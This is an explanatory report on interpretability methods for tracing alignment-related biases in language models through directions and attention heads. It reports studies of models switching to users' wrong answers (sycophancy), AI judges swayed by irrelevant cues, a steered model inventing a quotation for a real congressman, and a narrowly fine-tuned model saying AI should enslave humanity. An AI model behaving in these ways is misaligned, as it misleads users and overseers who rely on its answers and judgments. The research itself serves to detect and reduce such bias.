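# Tracing alignment-related bias through a language model with semantic directions and attention heads

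## Information flow in a language model and the kinds of bias traced

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its answers can shift because of details that have no bearing on the question, such as a user's passing guess, the sex of the person in a sentence, or a note that other reviewers liked an essay. To trace such a bias, researchers look for where the influence enters the network's computation and follow it to the output. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by analyzing its internal computations.

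Most of this tracing relies on directions and attention heads. A direction is a unit vector in the space of the model's internal states. The presence of a concept, such as "the user prefers this answer", seems to vary along it. An attention head is a small component that moves information from one word to another. The way information travels through the model explains why the two belong together.

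### From tokens to scores

The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in many of these studies, each embedding has 4,096 numbers and is then processed by 32 layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this process as a residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Each layer computes an output from the vector and adds it to the vector instead of replacing it.

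Each layer has an attention part and an MLP, or feedforward network. The attention part contains several heads, 32 per layer in Llama-3.1-8B. A head working at one position reads the residual streams at that position and earlier ones, computes how much weight to give each, and adds a weighted mixture of what it read to the stream at its own position. The MLP multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a common interpretation of the MLP as a kind of memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second adds stored information that goes with them. An MLP works on one position at a time (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025), so only heads move information between positions.

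That last fact explains much of the interest in heads. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice science questions. The correct answer to one was (D), helium, but when the user added a mistaken opinion in favour of (B), hydrogen, the model answered (B). Each prompt ended with the half-finished reply "I believe the answer is (", so the next token had to be a letter. The model computes that letter from the residual stream at the last position, but the user's opinion appears many tokens earlier. If the opinion changes the letter, a head or chain of heads must have carried information about it forward.

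Since every component only adds, the last state of the stream is a plain sum, which *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes out:

final state = embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

*From Concepts to Components* (2025) goes one step further and splits each layer's attention output into the contributions of its heads. In symbols, with L layers and H heads per layer,

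$$x^{L} = x^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{l,h} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m_{l}$$

where $x^{0}$ is the embedding, $a_{l,h}$ is the vector that head h of layer l adds at the position in question, and $m_{l}$ is the vector that the MLP of layer l adds there. For Llama-3.1-8B the sum has 1,057 terms: one embedding, 1,024 head outputs and 32 MLP outputs.

The model then multiplies the final state by an unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the final state with a token's column is that token's raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. In a multiple-choice test, the researcher only needs to compare the logits of "A", "B", "C" and "D".

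Tracing is feasible because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each of the 1,057 terms adds to the logit for "B", or replace the unembedding column with another direction and calculate how much each term adds along it. The dot product of an activation (any of these internal vectors) with a direction is its projection, which researchers interpret as the strength of the signal in that activation. These calculations measure only direct contributions. A head in an early layer may add nothing directly to the logit for "B" and still determine the answer, because later heads use its output.

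Before a head or an MLP reads the residual stream, the model normalises a copy of it, which keeps training stable. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the numbers and divides by their standard deviation; Llama 2 and other recent models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The stream itself doesn't change, so the sum above still holds. However, as *VISIT* (2023) describes, the model normalises the last state once more before converting it into scores, and the divisor in that step depends on all the terms together. Giving each component its own share of a logit requires treating this divisor as a constant, which makes the step linear, as Ferrando and colleagues explain. Many papers omit this final normalisation from their equations. The vectors in the stream also grow longer with depth, as Alam notes in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026), so the same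 raw projection can be a large part of the state in an early layer and a small part in a late one.

### Pretrained and alignment-tuned models

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining teaches the network to predict the next token across a very large body of text and produces a pretrained, or base, model. Alignment tuning then trains the model to follow instructions and human preferences. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example replies, where fine-tuning means any further training of an existing model on additional data. Developers may then apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse reply, or reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, use "alignment tuning" for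 whatever mixture of these steps separates a released base model from its instruction-following counterpart. This is the most practical usage because training methods differ between developers.

The distinction matters for tracing because a bias may come from either stage. Finding out which is difficult because tuned models read their prompts in a chat template, with markers for the user's turn and the model's turn, while base models have mostly learned from plain text. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found that four of six base models rarely gave correct answers in chat format. A model that gives no correct answers cannot abandon one, so it will appear immune to bias whether or not it is.

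### Three interventions

Reading a signal in the residual stream shows that it is present, and to learn whether the model uses it researchers have to interfere with the computation. Three operations recur throughout the literature:

- Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs.
- Ablation removes a component's output, or the part of an activation that lies along a direction.
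- Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another, to see what changes.

In the helium example, a researcher could record a head's output on the prompt without the opinion and paste it into the run with the opinion. If the answer changes back from (B) to (D), that head's output contributed to the switch.

### Five kinds of bias

"Alignment-related bias" is a loose label for several behaviours that alignment tuning is meant to prevent but sometimes makes worse. Researchers have studied five of them using semantic directions, attention heads or both.

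Cue-induced bias is a change of answer caused by an irrelevant cue in the prompt, such as the sentence "I've grown to believe that C is the answer" in a question whose answer is not C. Gupta and colleagues studied seven types of cue, including a true but irrelevant fact that points to a wrong option, worked examples with wrong labels, and a fabricated earlier turn in which the assistant chose the wrong letter. They counted a switch only where the model had answered correctly without the cue. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B switched to the cued answer on 5,953 prompts and kept the correct answer on 6,733. Results from the benchmark behind these prompts leave little doubt that the behaviour is common, but the rate varies widely. Gupta, Zhang and Jin found rates from 4% to 98% across four cue types and several tuned models.

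Sycophancy is the best-known of these biases. A sycophantic model agrees with a user's wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. Chen and colleagues distinguish this sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise, which is unwarranted flattery. Tracing work has concentrated on agreement, which can be measured against a correct answer. Tuning can make a model sycophantic even when nobody trained for it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, trained models on neutral preference pairs whose replies came from two different teacher models. The more sycophantic one teacher was relative to the other, the more sycophantic the student became.

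Social stereotyping has been studied for longer. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, define a stereotype as an over-simplified belief about a group of people and give the example "women are emotional", which they compare with the same sentence about men. Alam used a forced choice inside a role-play: "Who do you think is more trustworthy? Men or women?" Alam counted an answer as unfair if it picked a group and fair if it declined or hedged. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct gave unfair answers 80% of the time when the prompt asked for a direct answer and 22.5% of the time when it asked for step-by-step reasoning. Because a fair answer under this scoring is more or less a refusal, a search for the components behind "bias" might find components that govern refusing.

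Developers use language models to grade other models' answers, and these AI judges can be biased too. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) call a judge biased when it gives systematically different scores to answers that differ only in surface framing. Their judges scored answers from 1 to 10. One test added a line such as "92% of reviewers found this helpful" to an answer, and another put "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" before it, as if naming its author. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists other weaknesses found in earlier studies, including preferences for answers in a certain position and for longer answers. Reward models also tend to score longer answers higher. A reward model is typically a language model modified to output a single score instead of text. Alignment tuning uses these scores, so a reward model's bias can end up in the model it grades.

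Political slant is a model's tendency to take one side when writing about contested issues. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), which tested seven models in 14 languages with the Political Compass questionnaire, cites several earlier studies that found a tilt towards liberal or progressive positions. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the unfinished sentence "Medicare for All would" and steered the model along a direction that separates Republican from Democratic text. The model promised insurance for every American when steered to the left. Steering it to the right produced "be a nightmare for taxpayers", which the model credited to a real congressman, with a quotation that Tam could not trace to him.

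Emergent misalignment, which is misalignment that spreads from narrow fine-tuning, fits the word "bias" least well, because it need not involve a cue in the prompt or a social group. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary requests for help with code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. On a selected set of harmless questions unrelated to programming, the tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. When asked a question like "What do you think about humans and AI?", it might reply that AI should enslave humanity. Models trained on the same code did not develop this behaviour when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching purposes. This suggests that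 the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself.

This report includes this behaviour because it also appears to depend on directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a subspace (a small set of directions) already present in the model before fine-tuning. Removing it from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

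### "Bias" and "alignment" as technical terms

Both words in "alignment-related bias" also have a purely mathematical sense, and papers on the subject mix the two senses freely. In a network's equations, a bias is a constant, unrelated to prejudice, that a layer adds after multiplying by a matrix. Alam writes, in a paper about social bias, that a certain matrix "carries no bias", meaning that no constant is added after multiplying by it. Setting one head's input to zero therefore subtracts only that head's contribution.

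"Alignment" can also mean the angle between two vectors. The usual measure is the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Gupta and colleagues describe two bias directions in Llama as "anti-aligned" because their cosine is −0.25. The term here refers only to geometry, not to whether the model serves human interests.

### What a trace has to establish

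Tracing each of these biases means finding the layer and token position where its signal enters the residual stream, the heads that carry it, and what it changes downstream. Finding one of these does not reveal the others. Chen and colleagues observe that earlier searches for the heads behind sycophancy rarely distinguished heads that carry the user's opinion from heads that merely output the chosen answer. In the helium example, both kinds of head would carry a signal for (B) once the model had agreed with the user, but only the heads carrying the user's opinion would explain why it agreed.

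## Finding a direction that encodes a concept

To learn which heads carry the user's opinion in the helium question, researchers project each head's output onto a vector that represents the opinion. They estimate this vector from the model's activations on chosen examples, and the estimate depends on the examples, the formula, the layer and the token position.

### The linear representation hypothesis

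The approach assumes that concepts correspond to directions, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which states it in one sentence: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space."

The first evidence came from word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. By 2013 researchers had noticed that "king" minus "queen" gives roughly the same vector as "man" minus "woman". In 2016 a group studying gender stereotypes took the difference between the two vectors in each of ten such pairs, including "she" and "he". One direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences, a far larger share than for ten random vectors. The positions of occupation words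 along the she–he direction also correlated (0.51) with crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was. Removing the gender direction from the vectors of gender-neutral words then became a standard way to "debias" an embedding.

*What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, 2026) revisited that procedure with three embeddings. The leading gender direction accounted for about 48% of the variance among the pair differences, and the first five together for nearly 80%. Deleting the leading direction brought "direct bias", the average projection of neutral words onto the gender direction, close to zero. This result is almost guaranteed because the measure and the deletion use nearly the same vector. Scores fell more slowly and unevenly on a second test, which compares how close two sets of words lie to male and to female words. A single direction can therefore account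 for all of one measure of a bias but miss much of the bias itself.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the idea a formal statement. They start from pairs of output words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen". Each word y has an unembedding vector γ(y), its column in the matrix that produces the logits. The concept has a linear representation if every pair's difference points the same way:

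$$\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}) = \alpha\,\bar{\gamma}, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

Here $\bar{\gamma}$ is the same for all pairs and only the length α varies. Because a logit is a dot product, it follows that

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\,\lambda \cdot \bar{\gamma}$$

where λ is the model's final state. So $\bar{\gamma}$ also works as a probe: the projection of the state onto it gives the log-odds of the female word, up to scale. Park and colleagues prove a similar result for steering. Adding a suitable vector to λ raises the odds of "queen" over "king" and leaves unrelated choices alone, such as "King" against "king".

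They tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For 26, the pair differences lined up with the shared direction much better than the differences between 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) later extended the definition to concepts with no natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal.

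These theorems apply only to the final state, just before the unembedding, but most work on bias takes its directions from the middle layers. Also, multiplying all the final states by an invertible matrix and applying the matching inverse to the unembedding vectors leaves every output probability unchanged, but can change the angles between concept directions. Training therefore doesn't guarantee that an ordinary cosine between two directions is meaningful. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

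### Decodable, linear and used

Reports of "a sycophancy direction" often conflate three claims. The weakest is that the concept is decodable, meaning that some classifier can predict it from the activations. A stronger claim is that the concept lies along one direction, so the projection onto a single vector is enough to predict it. The third claim, which matters most for tracing a bias, is that the model uses the direction, meaning that changing the projection changes the output in the way the concept's name implies.

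The first two do not always occur together. According to Lee and colleagues, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week around a circle, which no single direction can capture. Such cases refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions. The weak version, that some are, is almost impossible to refute, because any concept that lacks a direction can be counted as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a specific model, layer, concept and dataset. The result can even depend on how the concept is defined. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

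A linear probe can also decode a concept across many examples even when no single direction steers them all. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, recorded activations while Llama-3.1-8B reasoned step by step. They patched each activation into a run that had to answer immediately, and labelled it by whether the answer was correct. A linear probe predicted this label on unseen questions with an average AUROC of 0.84. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) They then took the last state of the prompt that asked for an immediate answer and rotated it towards a direction built separately for each question. Accuracy over 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85%, but it stayed at 46% when they used the average of these directions over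 each task. The labels depended on knowing the right answers, so the separate directions may partly encode those answers.

### Estimating the direction

The simplest estimator is the difference of means. The researcher records the activation at a fixed layer and position for every example, averages each class and subtracts:

$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

Dividing v by its length gives a unit vector. The calculation involves no training and has no settings to tune.

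If the examples come in matched pairs, each pair has its own difference $d_i$, and the first principal component is the unit vector u that maximises $\sum_i (u \cdot d_i)^2$. The gender directions above were found this way. The average and the principal component give the same direction when all pairs differ in the same way. They give different directions when an irrelevant property varies strongly but with opposite signs in different pairs, because it cancels in the average but dominates the sum of squares. Centring the differences first would be a mistake, because it removes what the pairs share. The sign of u is arbitrary, so the researcher has to set it by checking which class scores higher.

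A linear probe looks for a boundary between the classes. The usual version is logistic regression, which models the probability of the positive class as

$$P(+ \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

and adjusts w and b until the predictions fit the labels, normally with a penalty on large weights. The direction is w. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) contrasts the two approaches: the difference of means depends only on the two class centres, while the probe takes every training activation into account and can separate the classes better.

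The linear discriminant starts from the means and corrects them for noise:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+} - \mu_{-})$$

where Σ is the covariance within the classes, a table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together once the class difference has gone. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, logistic regression on unlimited data arrives at this same vector, as *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient* (2014) notes. The same note proves that, when the class means differ, the logistic vector always makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with their difference. The two can be far apart, but they never point in opposite directions.

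Sparse autoencoders need no labels. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, so that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that the number of features that fit can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear readout has to recover each one. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that tries to undo this packing. It learns a large dictionary of directions $f_j$ and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

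$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j f_j, \qquad \text{with most } a_j = 0$$

Each $f_j$ is then a candidate direction. Lee and colleagues report that this method yielded many features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, including ones for gender bias and sycophancy. A researcher then has to inspect the texts on which a feature is active and decide what it represents. The concept the researcher wants may be missing or split over several features.

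### Why reading and steering may need different vectors

A two-dimensional example shows how much the choice of estimator can matter. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, and the average activation with the concept differs from the average without it by (1, 0). Only the first coordinate carries the concept. Both coordinates are noisy, and the noise is shared:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

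Multiplying $\Sigma^{-1}$ by (1, 0) gives a vector along (1, −0.8). Its cosine with the difference of means is $1/\sqrt{1.64} \approx 0.78$, an angle of about 39 degrees. The best classifier puts a large negative weight on the second coordinate, which on its own contains nothing about the concept, because subtracting it cancels noise that the two coordinates share.

The gain is considerable. If the noise is Gaussian and the classes are equally common, the two vectors compare as follows:

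| Vector | Gap between class means | Standard deviation within a class | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 69% |
| Best classifier, (1, −0.8) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 80% |

The ranking reverses for steering, where (1, 0) is the better direction. Adding it to an average activation without the concept gives an average activation with the concept. Adding (1, −0.8) changes the first coordinate by the same amount but also moves the second 0.8 standard deviations away from its average. If later layers use the second coordinate for something else, the model's behaviour will change for reasons unrelated to the concept.

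Neither vector scores attention heads reliably. Suppose a head writes (0, −1), which has no component along the concept. Its projection onto the classifier's unit vector is 0.62, so the head looks important, while the difference of means correctly gives it zero. If a head instead writes the shared noise, (1, 0.8), the difference of means gives it a score of 1 and the classifier only 0.28. A head's score along "the sycophancy direction" therefore depends partly on the estimator, and a ranking of heads is more credible if it holds under a different estimator.

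*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) calls the classifier's vector a filter, which best separates the classes, and the alternative a pattern, which best explains how the activations change with the label. With two classes, the pattern is the difference of means. Park and colleagues' theory also has separate vectors for reading a concept and steering it. The vector for reading it from the final state is $\bar{\gamma}$, and in their experiments the vector for steering it is $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar{\gamma}$. This covariance describes how unembedding vectors vary over the vocabulary, so it isn't the noise covariance of the example.

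Results from real models mostly support this. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) estimated "truth" directions in Llama 2 from true and false statements about cities, then added them while the model judged statements about Spanish vocabulary, such as the false claim that "fruta" means "goat". On the paper's scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model accepted false statements as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic direction scored 0.13 and the difference of means 0.77, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they scored 0.55 and 0.58, and the logistic direction was better at making true statements seem false (0.99 against 0.89). The advantage of the difference of means may shrink in larger models, but two sizes of one older model family are too few to tell.

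The plain difference of means is not always the best steering vector either. If the positive examples are also longer or more formal, those properties become part of the difference. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) proposes using covariances to find directions in which the unwanted classes vary more than the target class, and removing those parts of the difference before steering. Covariance can therefore help with steering too, as long as it is used to remove unwanted parts of the vector and not to add parts that cancel noise.

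### The contrast defines the concept

Every estimator except the sparse autoencoder starts from two groups of examples, and the difference between the groups determines what the direction means. There are at least three reasonable ways to form these groups for sycophancy.

One way is to label examples by input. The researcher gives the model the helium question with and without the user's opinion and takes the difference between the average activations. The same comparison works for an AI judge, with and without the line about 92% of reviewers. The resulting direction captures whatever the cue changes, including the opinion, the longer prompt, the first-person sentence and the extra mention of one letter. It may be just as strong when the model notices the opinion but ignores it as when it follows it.

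Labelling by behaviour keeps the cue in every prompt and compares cases where the model gave in to it with cases where it resisted. The switched and retained answers that Gupta and colleagues counted would form these two groups. The cue's presence cancels out because both groups contain it, but the model probably gives in more often on hard questions, so the direction may measure its uncertainty. At the last token, just before the model produces its letter, the direction may also simply record the decision.

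The remaining option is to label by response, comparing activations over text that shows the trait with activations over text that doesn't. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, did this for sycophancy and three other traits in the open model OLMo-3-7B. They prompted the model to show a trait or its opposite, generating 100 continuations per trait. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each continuation for the trait and for coherence, and they kept only those that passed both thresholds. The direction was the difference between the two groups' average activations over the generated tokens. Different ways of eliciting a trait all produced vectors that could steer the model, but each vector brought out a different aspect of the trait. Because the two groups also had different instructions, such a vector can partly encode the instruction.

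These directions can differ widely. Suppose the model adds a unit vector c to its state whenever the prompt contains a cue, and a perpendicular unit vector s whenever it is about to give in to the user, which happens on half of the cued prompts. Labelling by input then gives c + 0.5s, while labelling by behaviour gives s. The cosine between them is only 0.45, even though there is no noise and both are directions for "sycophancy". If flattering text has its own component t, perpendicular to c and s, labelling responses to prompts that contain no user opinion gives t, which has zero cosine with both directions.

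Hidden correlations can also put the wrong concept into a direction. In an example from Park and colleagues, French text is disproportionately about men, so a probe for French would also learn something about gender. A similar problem arose in *The Geometry of Truth*, where true statements about cities also tended to contain closely associated words, such as "Beijing" and "China". Inserting "not" reverses a statement's truth but keeps the association. Probes trained on both versions transferred better to other datasets, mainly to other negated statements. *The Geometry of Truth* also built a direction from probable and improbable text, without truth labels. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this direction scored 0.70 at making false statements seem true, close to the 0.77 scored by the direction built from true and false statements about cities. On the Spanish statements, truth and probability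 correlated at 0.95, which may explain why the two were so hard to tell apart.

### Choosing a layer and a token position

In the studies that Lee and colleagues survey, probes and steering usually work best in the middle of the network. One of these studies covered sycophancy, persuasion, refusal and three other behaviours, and the fifteenth layer of its 28-layer model was best for both methods. The formal theory covers the last layer, and nobody has explained why the clearest linear structure appears earlier. Researchers generally try several layers and keep the best. They have to choose the layer on separate data from the data used for the final score, because the best of many noisy results can look good by luck alone.

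The token position matters just as much. *The Geometry of Truth* used activations at the full stop that ends each statement. At the last word, the main variation sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. In the helium example, an activation at the user's letter can show that the model has encoded the user's opinion, while one at the final position can show which answer it is about to give. A direction estimated at one position may not mean the same thing at the other, which makes it harder to follow a single vector through the prompt.

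### Baselines for a probe

A probe's accuracy on its own training data means very little. *Probing the Probes* (2025) fitted logistic probes for 148 concepts, and every probe classified all its training examples correctly because the activations had far more dimensions than there were examples. With that many dimensions, a flat boundary can usually reproduce any labelling, even a random one.

Researchers therefore score probes on held-out examples, and closely related examples have to stay together in either the training set or the held-out set. Mehrafarin and Konstas took hundreds of activations from a typical chain of reasoning. Because activations from one chain resemble each other, they kept all activations from the same question in the same set. In a test for sycophancy, versions of one question with different cues should stay together for the same reason. Mehrafarin and Konstas also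 reported AUROC instead of accuracy, because only 17% of Llama's activations were positive and a probe that always predicted "negative" would have been 83% accurate.

A stricter test is to apply a probe to a different dataset. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested each task's probe on every other task. Across two models, 587 of 600 task pairs scored above chance, but in Llama the average AUROC fell from 0.84 within a task to 0.71 between tasks of the same reasoning type and 0.65 between tasks of different types. Much of what a probe learns can therefore be specific to its dataset. Probes for truth transferred better. In the two larger Llama 2 models, those trained on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary.

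Shuffling the labels reveals flaws in the procedure. The researcher assigns the labels at random and repeats the entire analysis, which should give a held-out AUROC near 0.5. A clearly higher score suggests that information has leaked between the training and test sets. Testing a random direction shows how much of the result an arbitrary vector would have achieved. If one group of prompts has an extra sentence, for example, the groups may differ so much that almost any vector separates them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used both controls to check their steering results.

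Random directions also provide a baseline for judging cosines. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/64, or 0.016, so even a value of 0.1 would be very unlikely by chance. This baseline is too lenient for directions computed from activations, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, and two unrelated contrasts can both reflect the same dominant variation. Directions computed from random splits of the same activations provide a fairer baseline.

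John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to test how well a probe can do by memorising. Each word in the vocabulary receives a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. Because words recur, a powerful enough probe can memorise the labels and still do well on new sentences, which ordinary shuffling would not reveal. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe with high accuracy and low selectivity may have learned the task itself, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence of what the model represents.

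## Testing whether the model uses the direction

A direction that predicts a bias may have no influence on the answer. Steering and directional ablation test whether it does.

### Steering and directional ablation

Let h be the residual stream at some layer and position, and v a unit vector. Steering adds a fixed amount of v:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Directional ablation removes however much of v the activation contains:

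$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

Because v has length one, the new projection is exactly zero. Everything perpendicular to v stays the same.

Steering tests whether a larger projection onto the direction is enough to switch the model's answer. In the helium example, a researcher could add the direction for "the user prefers (B)" to the model's activations on a prompt in which the user has no preference, and see whether the model now answers (B). The researcher could also ablate the direction, removing it from the activations on the prompt that does contain the opinion. If the model then returns to (D), the direction was necessary for the switch.

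Neither result implies the other. Steering can work through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use, and ablation can fail because the model also represents the opinion elsewhere. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier work in which normally inactive components took over when researchers ablated another component. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a direction.

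Ablation can also give the projection an abnormal value. Suppose the projection is about 8 on prompts without the opinion and 12 on prompts with it. Ablation sets it to 0, far outside the usual range for both kinds of prompt. Subtracting (h·v − 8)v from h instead sets the projection to 8, which removes the opinion's contribution and leaves an ordinary value.

### Checks on a causal claim

A large enough push in almost any direction will disrupt a model, so a changed output proves little by itself. Five checks make it more informative:

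- Adding v should strengthen the behaviour and subtracting it should weaken it. Damage might lower a judge's scores, but it is unlikely to bring biased scores back to their original values.
- The effect should grow with α. If nothing happens until the push is enormous, the model may simply have left its normal range.
- Random directions of equal size should do much less at the same layer and position. This matched random control only excludes the size of the push as the explanation, because in thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to anything the model reads. Directions for other concepts are a harder control.
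- The effect should hold on examples that played no part in estimating v or choosing the layer and strength.
- The model should keep its general abilities. A steered model that stops agreeing with users because it can no longer answer questions has not become less sycophantic.

### Steering an AI judge

The study of AI judges by Xu and colleagues includes some version of each check. They took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks and collected answers from six models. For each of seven types of cue, they made a favourable and an unfavourable version of each answer. The cues were a named author (prestige), a change in length (verbosity), other reviewers' verdicts (bandwagon), citations or complaints about missing ones (authority), tone (sentiment), a note about whether anyone had revised the answer (refinement), and the author's social identity (diversity).

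Unfavourable cues lowered the average score from each of the seven judges, by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and by as much as 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Favourable cues had little effect overall. With Llama-3.1-8B, a note that most reviewers disliked the answer lowered the score by 1.56 points, and even a note that most liked it lowered the score by 0.46. A bad review might justify a lower score, so the researchers also asked people to compare answers with and without four of the cues. The raters considered both versions equally good.

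Xu and colleagues recorded the activations of three judges, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, at the last token before the score. They kept only pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points in the expected direction. Three estimators summarised the differences within these pairs: the mean, the geometric median (which is less sensitive to outliers) and the first principal component. Another three were linear classifiers fitted to separate the clean activations from the affected activations furthest from them: a linear discriminant, logistic regression and a support vector machine.

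At layer 25 of Llama, the cosine was at least 0.91 between estimators of the same kind but only 0.55 to 0.65 between the two kinds, an angle of roughly 50 to 57 degrees. Vectors from the two kinds are far more similar than chance would produce, but an attention head can still score high on one and low on the other. A single axis captured only 39–47% of the variation among the differences, while five captured at least 83%, so "the bias direction" is one line through a small subspace.

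The researchers used development data to choose the layer and strength for steering Llama. They required at least 93% of outputs to be valid scores and limited how far steering could reorder the answers. They measured the effect by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points by which scores would have to move to turn one distribution of scores into another. The table compares four ways of shifting the scores of clean answers, using the unfavourable version of each cue.

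| Cue | Cue written into the text | Its own direction | Directions of other cues | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bandwagon | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Diversity | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Refinement | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Across six such experiments, the cue's own direction moved scores 5.9 to 11.1 times as far as random directions. The paper's abstract calls this an order of magnitude, but only the bandwagon direction reached that. In 97% of the configurations, a stronger push never produced a smaller shift. The push along the bandwagon direction did not fully preserve the judge's general ability. Afterward, 95% of outputs were still valid scores, but their rank correlation with the original scores was only 0.58, so the judge was also ranking the answers differently. Random pushes of equal size left the correlation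 at 0.95.

Subtracting the direction closed 52–62% of the gap between the biased and clean score distributions for authority, bandwagon and refinement bias, measured on the same pairs used to find the directions. On held-out pairs it closed 45–54%, still far more than the 9–15% closed by having a language model rewrite the answer to remove the cue.

### A bias direction or a low-score direction

When pairs are selected by their change in score, every pair for an unfavourable cue has a lower score on the biased side, so the difference between the activations must include whatever the model uses to express a lower score. Adding that difference to a clean answer could therefore lower its score without involving the cue. Reverse steering, which subtracts the difference from a biased answer, could likewise raise the score by offsetting the cue's effect, so it does not test whether the direction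 is necessary for the bias.

The problem is most serious near the output. In the last layer, the state at this position determines the score almost directly through the unembedding matrix. Three of the four largest effects in the table come from the last layer and the fourth from the layer before it, so these effects are not very surprising. Results from earlier layers are better evidence. At layer 15, a push of strength 5.7 along the logistic direction for bandwagon still moved scores by 1.74 points.

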